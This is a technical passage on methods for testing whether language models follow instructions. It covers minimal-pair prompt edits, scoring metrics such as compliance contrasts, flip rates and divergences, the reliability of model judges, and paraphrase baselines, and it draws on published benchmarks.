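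When an instruction is difficult, a model that follows it can look like one that ignores it. One item in *Inverse IFEval* is to write an introduction to China's Grand Canal with the letter b added to the end of every word. Claude 4 Opus began "Theb Grandb Canalb" and went on like that at length, but it failed the item because it added the wrong letters to a few words, such as "unifytb". The instruction had clearly affected the answer. To test whether a model uses an instruction, it would be better to choose something the model can easily do but wouldn't do unprompted, such as starting the answer with the word "canal".

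### Changing only the target instruction

Suppose the tester replaces "Keep it short." with "I really need you to write a full page this time!" A longer answer might be a response to the requested length, the urgency, or the hint that an earlier answer was disappointing. "Write a full page." is a better replacement because it changes the requested length but keeps the original's tone and is almost as short. It can also go in the same place. If the tester moved it from the end of the prompt to the beginning, any difference in the output could come from either the new instruction or its new position.

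The context can also hint at the old instruction. If the prompt includes a two-sentence sample answer, the sample still suggests brevity after the tester has swapped "keep it short" for "write a full page". The tester should remove the sample from both prompts or replace it with one that favors neither instruction.

*KCIF* doesn't always keep its prompts this similar. The prompt for adding a fixed string to the end of the answer also warns against extra characters, quotation marks, spaces and new lines, while the prompt that asks for the option's letter includes none of this. A lower score could come from the added string, the warnings or the longer prompt.

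It is easy to accidentally make a format instruction harder to follow when changing it. Suppose an assistant normally answers a question about packing for a week's holiday with bullet points, and the target instruction is "Use bullet points." Changing it to "Write one paragraph of exactly 90 words." would be a bad edit, because it also requires the model to count. A model that writes one paragraph of 97 words fails the item, even though it clearly responded to the request for a paragraph. "Use one paragraph." is a better edit because it changes only the layout.

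When an instruction concerns content, the context may be why a pair fails to separate following from ignoring. Suppose the prompt contains an accurate passage about Sherlock Holmes and asks who wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The target instruction is "Answer only from the passage." and the edit is "Answer only from your own knowledge." The wording matches well, but both instructions lead to Arthur Conan Doyle. One fix is to use a false passage, as in an *Inverse IFEval* item that credits the novel to H. G. Wells and tells the model to answer from the passage alone. With that passage in both prompts, a model that follows the instructions will answer Wells under the target instruction and Conan Doyle under the edit. The prompts are still a minimal pair because the context changes identically in both.

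A tester who changes an instruction about the scope of a task can easily add a second request by accident. Suppose a user wants help with the spelling in a letter to a landlord, which has two paragraphs with three misspelled words in each. The target instruction is "Correct only the first paragraph." Changing it to "Correct the whole letter properly." widens the scope, but "properly" might also lead the model to fix the grammar or soften the tone. The model would probably correct the whole letter by default, so the new instruction hardly tests anything. "Correct only the second paragraph." is better because it requires the same amount of work as the original, and the tester can see which three words have changed. If the default is to correct all six words, both instructions depart from it, and a model that ignores them will visibly make the same mistake on both prompts.

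### Running the edit in both directions

A test that only asks for longer answers can't distinguish a model that follows length instructions from one that writes a page whenever the prompt mentions length. The test also needs instructions to be brief, paired with questions that the model answers at length by default. Otherwise it can miss that a model's default has only flipped, as it did in the models that Jang and colleagues trained on reversed prompts.

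Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, designed tests with this kind of balance. They used nine datasets in which the model has to sort texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and changed only the answer words. A *verbalizer* is the mapping from each class to its answer word. In the "natural" condition, the model has to call a positive review "positive", "1" or "yes". In the "neutral" condition, it has to use an unrelated word, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative. In the "unnatural" condition, it has to call a positive review "negative", "0" or "no". With 12 verbalizers for each dataset and 100 examples for each combination, there were 10,800 prompts.

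Li and colleagues' six neutral verbalizers form three pairs, each using the same two labels with opposite meanings. "Foo" means positive in one verbalizer and negative in the other. The other pairs use "lake" and "river" and two airport codes. A model that answers "foo" to every review will average 50% across the pair, as with the reversed prompts. If it were tested only with the verbalizer where "foo" means positive, it could get a decent score on a set with many positive reviews.

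Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral words, and the strongest ones, including GPT-4, scored almost the same with both. A model is unlikely to call a film review "foo" out of habit, so those models must have been using the mapping in the instruction. With unnatural words, GPT-4 scored 15.7 percentage points lower than with natural words, and ChatGPT scored 11.8 points lower. When the models had to swap the class names themselves, such as "positive" and "negative", both averaged close to 50%, about the same as guessing.

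But the models weren't guessing, because they followed the swap on one task and ignored it on another. On film reviews, swapping the class names lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 5%, and ChatGPT's rose slightly. On SICK, a natural language inference dataset, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 99% and ChatGPT's by 96%. A model that guesses between two answers is right about half the time, so GPT-4's score near zero means it kept giving the usual label. Its average across the two tasks still looks like chance. Anyone reporting a score near chance on a two-way swap should check for this by looking at the tasks separately.

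Li and colleagues suggest that swapping labels is harder in inference because inference takes more reasoning than judging sentiment. Asking the models to think step by step helped a lot on inference and much less on sentiment. It raised both models above chance overall, but GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower with swapped labels than with natural ones. The explanation also doesn't account for why swapping the labels badly affected ChatGPT but not GPT-4 on one of the two datasets about whether sentences mean the same thing.

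The unnatural words also differed in difficulty. For the largest model in each family, swapping "1" and "0" was easiest, then "yes" and "no", then the class names. A tester can use a graded set like this to find how strong a habit must be to override the instruction, which is more informative than a single pass or fail. The models are now far out of date (the GPT-4 version was from March 2023), but the method is still in use. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same 12 verbalizers to the same nine datasets.

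### Items on which nothing should change

A model might pass every swap by following any instruction in its input, including ones that don't apply. To catch this, the tester needs items where the edit shouldn't change the output.

Conditional instructions are a convenient source of pairs. For example, "If the answer is a number, add one to it" should change the answer to "How many days are there in a leap year?" from 366 to 367, but leave the answer to "What is the capital of Norway?" as Oslo. A model that ignores the instruction gets only the Norway question right. If a model answers "Oslo 1" or starts to discuss whether Oslo is a number, the instruction has affected the output in the wrong way. Both questions are needed because the leap year question shows whether the model uses the instruction at all, and the Norway question shows whether it uses it only where it applies.

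*KCIF* calls such items distractors. Its introduction reports that they cause a drop of up to 30%, while its main results give 20%. For most distractors, the more detailed results show drops of 5–10% for the Llama models, 10–15% for frontier models such as GPT-4o, and 20–30% for the Phi and Qwen families.

One kind of distractor led to much bigger falls, 55–75% in most models and 35% in frontier ones, but it wasn't a reliable test. The instruction was to reverse the answer and alternate its capital letters, and the answer was a number. Digits have no capitals, but a number with two or more digits can still be reversed. According to a footnote in *KCIF*, the instruction was sometimes "partially applicable". A model that printed 0521 for 1250 might therefore have been following the prompt. Before using a no-change item, the tester should check that no part of the instruction applies.

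A no-change item can also reveal a problem with the edit. If adding the sentence about numbers makes answers about capitals longer or more hesitant, it may do the same to answers about leap years, where the tester is less likely to notice.

### The cost of unusual demands

Instructions that go against a model's habits expose its default well, partly because people seldom give them. Few users, for example, need ten questions answered with exactly five mistakes. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their instructions are meaningful in practice, but compare them to the problems in an IQ test, which can measure intelligence even though people rarely meet them in daily life.

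That comparison would be more convincing if Zhang and colleagues had shown that models with high scores on *Inverse IFEval* are also better at following everyday requests that go against their habits. They do compare it with IFEval, an older benchmark of 541 prompts whose requests a program can check, such as ones about length or capital letters. The rankings differ a good deal. The version of Qwen3-235B that doesn't reason first is fifth on IFEval and, going by the paper's chart, thirteenth on *Inverse IFEval* (the text says fifteenth). Zhang and colleagues conclude that their benchmark reveals an extra dimension of instruction following. It may, but the rankings would also differ if the benchmark measured something users hardly ever need.

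Ordinary requests have the opposite weakness, because a model might satisfy them even without being told to. LLM Stats, a website that compiles benchmark results, listed a score of 0.95 on IFEval for Qwen3.5-27B in June 2026. Without also knowing what the model does by default, we can't tell how many of IFEval's requests it would have satisfied anyway.

Failure rates on unusual items can also overstate how often a model will fail in use. Suppose 5% of the instructions an assistant receives go against its default, and it ignores 40% of those. If its default satisfies all the others, users will see it fail on 2% of their instructions. A test made up only of instructions that go against the default would give a failure rate of 40%. That rate is correct for those instructions, but an operator who wants to know how often users will be disappointed needs the 2% figure.

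An odd instruction may also look like a mistake. Li and colleagues assume that people would find the swapped labels easy to follow, which is probably true if someone explains the exercise. Without that explanation, an employee told to file good reviews under "negative" might well think the manager had mixed up the two words and quietly file them under "positive". A model that gives the usual labels for the same reason has processed the instruction and overridden it, which is different from never using it.

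The demand doesn't have to be that strange. It needs a low default rate, and a neutral demand can have one without contradicting anything, as "foo" and "bar" do. Keeping an ordinary demand and finding contexts where the model would do the opposite by default is often better still. "Keep it short" is a common request, and it becomes diagnostic when the assistant would otherwise answer the question with a full page. An operator with permission to use records of real conversations can pick out the questions that received long answers and rerun them with "keep it short" added. If the test also includes stranger items, their results should go in a separate column.

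## Scoring the change

Different ways of scoring the outputs can give very different impressions of the same model. For example, a tester might send an assistant 200 questions with "answer in at most 50 words", then with no instruction about length, then with "answer in at least 150 words", and use a program to count the words in each answer.

| Instruction | 50 words or fewer | 51 to 149 words | 150 words or more |
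|---|---|---|---|
| "At most 50 words" | 184 (92%) | 14 (7%) | 2 (1%) |
| None | 176 (88%) | 18 (9%) | 6 (3%) |
| "At least 150 words" | 44 (22%) | 86 (43%) | 70 (35%) |

### Compliance rates and contrasts

The compliance rate for the original instruction, averaged over the questions, is

P(y satisfies I | x, I) = 0.92

That sounds like an assistant that pays attention to word limits. But 88% of its answers were that short without the instruction, so it makes sense to subtract them:

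P(y satisfies I | x, I) − P(y satisfies I | x) = 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04

The instruction made a net difference of 8 answers in 200. An operator could probably delete it without users noticing.

For a swap, the *compliance contrast* is how much more often the output satisfies the new instruction when the prompt contains it than when the prompt contains the old one:

P(y satisfies I′ | x, I′) − P(y satisfies I′ | x, I) = 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34

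The assistant rarely writes 150 words by default, so these 34 percentage points are good evidence that it uses length instructions at least sometimes. They don't show that "at most 50 words" caused the short answers in the first row.

The assistant may be about equally responsive to both instructions, even though the upper limit produced a change of 4 points and the swap produced a change of 34. Only 12% of the default answers broke the upper limit, so the instruction could remove at most 12 points, and it removed about a third of them. The swap's 34 points were also about a third of a possible 99.

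The swap contrast also uses answers written under "at most 50 words" as its baseline, and that limit may have prevented some long answers. The new limit gained 34 points in the swap contrast and 32 compared with no instruction. This gap is small, but it would be larger for an assistant that often writes long answers by default.

Both contrasts are net figures. An increase of 8 short answers could mean that 8 answers became short and none became long, or that 20 became short and 12 became long. The second pattern would look much more like random variation. To tell these patterns apart, the tester should keep the answers paired by question and count the changes in each direction.

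When the default rate is zero, the compliance rate equals the contrast. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested whether coding agents added the comment "// @tracked" to functions when a configuration file told them to. Without the file, none of the 524 functions written in 50 runs had the comment, and the 95% upper bound on the default rate was 0.73%. Almost any compliance with the file was therefore a response to it.

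Neither score measures damage to the rest of the answer. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) told two small models not to use things like commas, colons or the word "the". According to automated checkers, the models complied in 94% and 96% of responses on average, but the quality of the compliant responses collapsed.

### Followed, kept the default or did something else

A compliance contrast counts every failure the same, so with the instruction "at least 150 words", a 140-word answer scores no better than a 20-word one. Sorting the outputs after a swap into three groups is more informative: those that followed the new instruction, those that kept the default, and those that did something else. In the example, the shares are roughly 35%, 22% and 43%. Many answers in the last group are probably longer than usual but still too short, which suggests that the assistant responds to the instruction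 without fully following it.

The shares are rough because the default length varies by question. Without an instruction, 18 questions got answers of 51 to 149 words. If their answers were of similar length after the swap, those answers count as defaults. The tester should compare each answer with the default for the same question rather than use one cut-off for all questions.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, used a similar split to study conflicting instructions. They put two incompatible instructions in one prompt, such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words", and gave one of them priority. Programs then counted the responses that followed only the priority instruction, only the other one, or neither. When one instruction called for French and the other for English, a response in both languages counted as neither. If a response commented on the contradiction,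 the researchers removed the comment before checking the rest.

GPT-4o satisfied 86–91% of the demands when it received them one at a time. When two demands conflicted, it satisfied the one with priority but not the other in 41% of responses on average. Some of the remaining 59% satisfied neither demand, so we can't count them all as cases where the model obeyed the other one.

Geng and colleagues also ran prompts in which neither demand had priority. They calculated a *constraint bias*,

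(R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of responses that satisfy only one demand or only the other. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures which demand a model tends to satisfy when nothing else decides the matter. But it leaves out responses that satisfy neither. A model that satisfies one demand in 2% of responses and the other in none gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a model that satisfies one every time. The three shares should therefore appear next to it.

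### Flip rate and divergence

When each output is one of a few fixed answers, the *flip rate* is the share of items on which the answer changes after the edit:

flip rate = (number of items with a different answer) / (number of items)

The flip rate is easy to calculate and doesn't require the tester to know the right answer. If the answers are yes or no and the new instruction calls for the opposite answer on every item, a model that follows instructions perfectly has a flip rate of 100%, and one that ignores the edit has a flip rate of 0%. With three or more options, the model may flip to a wrong answer.

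Sampling also causes flips. If a model outputs "yes" in 70% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Running the original prompt twice shows how many flips to expect from sampling alone.

The flip rate can also miss real changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Its most likely answer is still "yes", so nothing flips. To register smaller changes like this, the tester can compare the whole distributions. If P is the distribution over answers before the edit and Q the distribution after it, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

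KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

where k runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the distributions are the same and large when answers that used to be common become rare. It has no upper limit and changes if P and Q trade places. If an answer that was possible before the edit has zero probability after it, the divergence is infinite, which is awkward for a tester who estimates Q from 20 runs.

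The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids these problems by comparing both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

This divergence lies between 0 and 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Yang and colleagues found that divergences calculated for each prompt detect small effects far better than flip rates do. A tester still has to compare them with the divergences that a paraphrase produces.

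Neither divergence shows which way the output moved. Suppose two models label a film review as positive, negative or neutral, both with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The tester then edits the instruction to require the opposite of the review's sentiment, so the correct answer becomes "negative". The first model's probabilities change to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, so it usually follows the new instruction. The second model's change to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, so it usually answers "neutral". The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.33 for both. A large divergence is evidence that the edit affected the model, but to get evidence that the model followed the instruction, the tester has to check whether the probability of "negative" rose.

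### The log-probability difference

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to each next word or piece of a word) can ask how much the instruction raised the probability of a particular output:

log p(y | x, I) − log p(y | x)

A positive value means that y is more likely with the instruction than without it. If y satisfies the instruction, the sign shows whether the instruction made a correct output more or less likely, which the divergences don't show. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) averages a similar difference over prompts and the model's own responses to get the *mutual information* between prompts and responses. This average measures how strongly responses depend on prompts, but not whether they follow the instructions in them.

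The difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the instruction raises the probability of y from 0.3 to 0.6, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. It is also 0.69 if the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, even though the model will still almost never produce y, so the tester should also check what the model writes. *COFFEQA* (2026), which alters passages to create new training questions, scores both whether the model gives the answer that the altered passage calls for and how much the passage contributed to predicting that answer. It uses both scores because the right answer alone doesn't show that the passage had any influence.

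Length also distorts the score. The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an average gain of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over 200 tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this, but it can hide the effect when an instruction changes only the first word, such as from "Yes" to "No".

The term p(y | x) can mean two things. It may be the probability of y when the tester deletes the instruction, or the average probability of y over the instructions that someone might have given. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, approximate the average. For each training example, they had a model write four alternative instructions, I₁ to I₄, from the input alone, and calculated

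log p(y | x, I) − log [¼ Σₖ p(y | x, Iₖ)]

The goal was to find training examples in which the output depends on the instruction. Some outputs don't, such as a factual answer that might suit both "answer the question" and "summarize the passage".

The score depends heavily on the alternatives. Scoring the two-sentence reply about red wine against "translate this into Welsh" and "write a poem about grapes" would give "keep it short" a high score even if it had no effect on length, because the reply would be very unlikely under either alternative. "Answer the question" is a much better alternative because the reply could plausibly follow from it. Kadasi and colleagues address this problem with a second version of the score, which uses the alternatives that make the output most likely.

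### A signed coefficient for directed change

If the edit can push the output in two opposite directions, a regression can measure directed change. For each prompt i, let dᵢ be +1 when the instruction pushes one way and −1 when it pushes the other, and let Δᵢ be the change in the output from the default. The model is

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is whatever the instruction doesn't explain. The coefficient β is positive if outputs tend to move the way the instruction asks, negative if they move the opposite way, and near zero if there is no consistent direction.

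Yang and colleagues used this method to study bias by swapping the gendered words in short biographies and measuring the log-odds that a model would call the person a professor rather than a nurse. For Qwen3-32B, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, because the log-odds were usually so far from zero that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the label. Someone looking only at flips might have dismissed the consistent bias that the coefficient showed.

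For length, the tester could use "answer at length" as +1 and "keep it short" as −1, with an equal number of prompts for each. Suppose answers become 120 words longer under the first instruction and 10 words shorter under the second. Then β is (120 + 10) / 2, or 65 words. If a model instead adds 50 words whenever a prompt mentions length, the two changes cancel and β is correctly zero.

But β would also be 65 if answers became 130 words longer under "answer at length" and didn't change at all under "keep it short", so the tester should also report the average change for each instruction. The method needs outputs that can be measured on a scale, so it doesn't suit a swap from "answer in rhyme" to "answer in French".

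### Open-ended text

Several of these scores assume that outputs fall into a few categories, which free text seldom does. Two replies to the same prompt are rarely identical, so a flip rate for whole replies would be close to 100% even without an edit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two samples of 20 replies with none in common would be 1. So the tester has to reduce each reply to the feature the instruction is about, such as its length, its language or whether it contains a list, and calculate the score from that.

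Testers should use a program to measure the feature when one can do so. Shin points out that a word counter can check whether an answer has fewer than 400 words. The tester still needs to decide some details before seeing the results, such as whether headings count towards the limit.

Yang and colleagues note that some commercial models don't provide token probabilities, and that next-token probabilities aren't meaningful for open-ended text. Repeated sampling can replace them. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) ran each prompt ten times and kept the prompts for which at least 70% of the valid runs gave the same answer. After deleting part of a prompt, it measured the drop in that answer's share of runs as a fraction of the original share. If the answer appeared in nine runs out of ten before the deletion and three out of ten after it, the score is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9,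 or about 0.67. The method sets negative scores to zero, so it doesn't register a deletion that makes the original answer more common.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate for one prompt. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. A tester who wants an average over many prompts will usually learn more by adding prompts than by running each one more often. A tester can also use an open model to calculate the probability of a commercial model's text, but this measures how likely the open model is to write that text, not how likely the commercial model is.

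Human raters can judge features that programs can't, such as whether a letter sounds apologetic. They tend to agree more when asked whether a text follows an instruction than when asked which text they prefer. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of outputs in which one output follows the instruction and the other doesn't. On a sample of 80 pairs, two expert raters agreed 94% of the time, compared with 63% and 66% in two earlier datasets of general preferences. Some of the difference comes from selection, since Zeng and colleagues rewrote or removed pairs that had no objectively better output.

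### When the judge overlooks the instruction too

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model judge the outputs instead. The judge may have the same tendencies as the model it grades. Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar to test how well such judges can tell which of two outputs follows an instruction. In 319 of the pairs, the output that didn't follow the instruction often looked better superficially, for example because its tone was more polished. The best judge based on GPT-4 picked the right output in 82.8% of these harder pairs, while expert raters agreed on 95% of a sample of them.

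Another experiment used sums in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In base 9, 75 + 48 is 134, but ignoring the instruction and adding in base 10 gives 123. The judge saw a correct solution and one presented as base 9 but worked out in base 10. GPT-4 itself had got these sums wrong when given at most four worked examples.

When judging solutions to base-9 sums, GPT-4 picked the correct one only 21% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. It mostly preferred the solution that ignored the instruction. On the same sums in base 10, it was right 64% of the time. Asking it to reason first raised the base-10 figure to 84% but left the base-9 figure at 22%. Accuracy on both rose above 90% when GPT-4 first wrote its own criteria and its own solution, which is surprising because it had got these sums wrong before.

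Weaker judges had similar trouble with instructions that asked for an unhelpful answer. Llama 2 picked the unhelpful answer in 6% of cases, although it was almost always right with the normal instruction. No judge was good at checking constraints such as "exactly 23 words". GPT-4's best result was 56%, which is another reason to leave counting to a program.

How a judge's error affects the test depends on the score used. Suppose a judge overlooks "use base 9" when grading a model that always adds in base 10. The judge will approve the model's answers whether or not the prompt mentions base 9. The compliance rate will be close to 100%, but the contrast between the two prompts will be about zero, which is correct for this model. If another model does follow the instruction, the judge will reject its base-9 answers and approve its base-10 ones, so the contrast will be negative.

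More generally, let s be the share of satisfying outputs that the judge accepts, and f the share of failing outputs that it accepts by mistake. If these shares are the same for both prompts, then

measured contrast = (s − f) × true contrast

A judge that accepts 90% of satisfying outputs and 10% of failing ones would shrink the 34-point contrast in the word-limit example to about 27 points. If a judge accepts failing outputs more often than satisfying ones, as the judge that overlooks base 9 does, the contrast changes sign.

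### How more recent judges do

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a response met a single criterion. On a set of difficult cases, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on responses that meet the criterion and its accuracy on those that don't. Guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%, GPT-5.1 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and OpenAI's o3 85%. Since s − f is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, a true contrast of 34 points on cases this hard would be measured as about 4 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 15 with GPT-5.1 and 22 with Gemini 3 Pro.

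These figures are not typical error rates, because the set contains only cases on which four other judges had repeatedly disagreed. On easier disputed cases, the best judges scored about 90%. The labels for the difficult cases came from o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which gives o3 an advantage. People agreed with a sample of the benchmark's labels only 85% of the time.

The choice of judge can change the score more than the edit does. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same responses, and the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges gave reasons and checked one criterion at a time, the range narrowed to 62–74%. The same judge should therefore grade the outputs from both versions of a prompt, using the same grading prompt.

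Some newer judges are much better at setting aside their own beliefs. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told judges to grade answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it fell by at most 2.8 points on any question set. Accuracy hardly fell when the new reference matched what a judge already believed, so the judges could make the comparison. Setting beliefs aside matters when the changed instruction calls for a false answer, such as crediting *The Hound of the Baskervilles* to H. G. Wells.

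A judge's reliability also depends on the kind of instruction. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found judges better at checking numerical and format requirements than at checking style or fit to a situation. But Pan and colleagues found that most judges did worse than average on format, and they suggested checking it with programs. A judge that does well on average may therefore be unreliable for a particular instruction.

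### Checking the judge and hiding the prompt

Before using a judge, the tester should try it on answers already known to satisfy or violate the instruction. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested four candidate judges this way on 500 pairs of tasks and constraints. For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang and colleagues compared judges with human experts and raised the judges' accuracy from 88% to 98% by choosing a judge and a prompt format for each type of instruction and adding scoring notes with examples. The 98% is probably a little high if they made these choices using the same responses on which they measured it.

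The score also depends on how much of the text the judge sees. *LIFT* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 305 pairs of constraints and responses. Showing the judge only the part of the text that the constraint governs mattered more than changing the judge model, which made a difference of between 4 and 17 points. It also helps to check whether the verdict stays the same when the tester asks in a slightly different way. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) changes the grading prompt or the form of the response while keeping the meaning, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) reverses the order of the two answers and varies the grading criteria.

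Another safeguard is blind matching. The tester shows a rater, either a person or a model, the question, both instructions and one output from each prompt, all in random order, and asks which output answers which instruction. A rater that sees "use base 9" and "use base 10" side by side should be less likely to overlook the difference. The tester should first remove any opening like "Here is a detailed answer", because it reveals the instruction even if the answer that follows is only two sentences long.

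If the edit had no effect, raters will be right about half the time. If raters with accuracy a are always right when they can see a relevant difference and guess when they can't, the share of pairs with such a difference is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 80% would then mean that about 60% of pairs have a visible, relevant difference. An accuracy well below 50% suggests that either the outputs changed in the opposite direction to the edit or the raters are getting the instructions backwards. Testing the raters on a few handwritten pairs can show which.

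Matching measures whether answers change in the direction the instruction changed, not whether they comply with it. A rater given answers of 45 and 100 words will correctly match the longer one to "at least 150 words", although it is 50 words short. In the word-limit example, matching would credit the assistant for many of the 86 answers that fail under the compliance contrast.

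## Separating a response to meaning from a response to rewording

An accurate score shows how much the output changed after an edit, but not whether the new demand or the new wording caused the change. Suppose an assistant answers in bullet points when the prompt says "use bullet points" and in a paragraph when it says "use one paragraph". If it also shifts toward paragraphs when the prompt says "use bulleted lists", which asks for the same thing as "use bullet points", then part of the first change was probably a reaction to the new words. A tester who compared only the first two prompts would give the assistant too much credit for following instructions.

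Testing only the paraphrase leads to the opposite mistake, because an assistant that always writes bullet points gets a perfect score for robustness to paraphrase. Researchers usually consider this robustness desirable. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, argues that users generally prefer models with low sensitivity because they can't always find the best wording; this holds as long as the model is doing what they asked.

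*RAIN-Merging* (2026), which presents a method for improving instruction following in reasoning models, relies too heavily on a paraphrase test. It uses GPT-4o to reword each of 200 IFEval prompts three times, then divides accuracy on the reworded prompts by accuracy on the originals. The paper treats well-preserved accuracy as evidence that the model captures what users mean, but a model that satisfied all the requests by default would also get a ratio of 1. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes earlier work in which robots did as well with paraphrased or even nonsensical instructions as with the originals, because they repeated a memorised movement each time.

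### Four possible results

Running both edits gives one of four results. In this table, a swap "works" only if it causes directed change.

| | The swap works | The swap doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Output is stable under paraphrase | The model probably uses what the instruction asks for | The model ignores the instruction, or can't or won't do what the new one asks |
| Output is unstable under paraphrase | The demand or the wording may have caused the change, so the tester has to compare the two effects | The model reacts to wording but not to the demand, or the paraphrases changed the meaning |

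Most testers hope for the top left result, but it applies only to the demands they tried. An assistant that switches reliably between bullet points and paragraphs might still ignore "answer in French". A tester who ran only a paraphrase test would mistake the top right result for success. Several of the models that Webson and Pavlick called "too robust" belong there.

A model with the bottom left result may well both use the instruction and be erratic. If rewording turns 8 more answers in 100 into paragraphs and the swap turns 41 more, the demand clearly matters. If the figures are 24 and 26, there is little reason to think it does.

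The bottom right result seems odd, but Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, found something similar in models that score how well a caption fits a photograph. Lee paraphrased captions and, separately, made them false by changing an object, a colour or a number. For a model called EVA02-CLIP, a false detail lowered the score by 0.030 on average, while a paraphrase shifted it by only 0.005. For the largest SigLIP model tested, a false detail lowered the score by only 0.002, while a paraphrase shifted it by 0.013. That model preferred the true caption 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Although Lee tested captions rather than instructions, the results show why judging whether a model is stable under rewording requires comparing the effect of rewording with the effect of a change in meaning.

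### An edit changes more than its meaning

Yang and colleagues show why a test needs a paraphrase baseline. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, leaving out those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. When they swapped the gendered words, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they had another model reword one randomly chosen sentence instead, 14.1% of the answers changed. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but without the second result, the first would have looked like a worrying sensitivity to gender.

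The paper's abstract reports only that a 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). So comparing against the paraphrase baseline removed most, but not all, of the apparent effect in the larger model.

Changing a patient's gender in a text requires changing some of its words. Other words could have conveyed the same change and might have had a different effect, so "the effect of gender on the answer" has no single value. Researchers in causal inference call this a compound treatment. Swapping an instruction is also a compound treatment, because "use one paragraph" and "use bullet points" differ in the format they specify, in their vocabulary, and perhaps in how often they appeared in the model's training data.

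Larger edits change more of a model's answers, even when they keep the meaning. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B three yes/no questions about each of 100 patients: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as lab tests. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers about managing at home, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. For clinic visits, the flip rate rose from 5% to 13%. It stayed flat for resources, where the model nearly always answered yes. An edit that changes the meaning would therefore seem to have less effect when compared with a much larger paraphrase, and more when compared with a much smaller one.

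For this reason, they matched each paraphrase to the size of the edit it was a baseline for, allowing the paraphrasing model up to 50 attempts. For example, a gender swap changed a single token in the description of a patient whose arms sometimes hurt after sneezing, so the matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one. Long edits were much harder to match. When the edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and all the rest were too small.

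The 100 patients came from MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues retested this with four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as "really". With three questions, five measures of change and two sizes of Llama 3.1, this made 120 tests. After a correction for running many tests, only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase, all of them for colourful language and the smaller model.

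The five measures are different ways of scoring the same runs, so the 120 tests are not independent. There were 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and the 5 significant tests came from 2 of them. Those effects may also be slightly inflated, because some paraphrases matched with colourful edits changed fewer tokens than the edits did.

A weaker baseline would have led to a different conclusion. Yang and colleagues also tried adding one irrelevant sentence, in which the patient mentions bringing a family member to the appointment. In the smaller model, colourful language caused 26 percentage points more flips on the home-management question than the added sentence did, and 17 points more than the matched paraphrase did. Hesitant phrases had a significant effect compared with the added sentence, but not compared with the matched paraphrase.

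Sampling noise is an even weaker baseline. When the researchers ran each prompt ten times, 14 of the 24 combinations differed from the original by more than repeated runs of the same prompt would. But 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect beyond the paraphrase baseline. The researchers acknowledge that some of this gap may come from the two tests using different statistics. Still, a tester who controls only for sampling noise could easily mistake a reaction to rewording for a reaction to meaning.

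### Checking that the test can find an effect

Such a demanding baseline might hide real effects. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. The test can therefore detect a large effect, but this result doesn't show how well it detects small ones.

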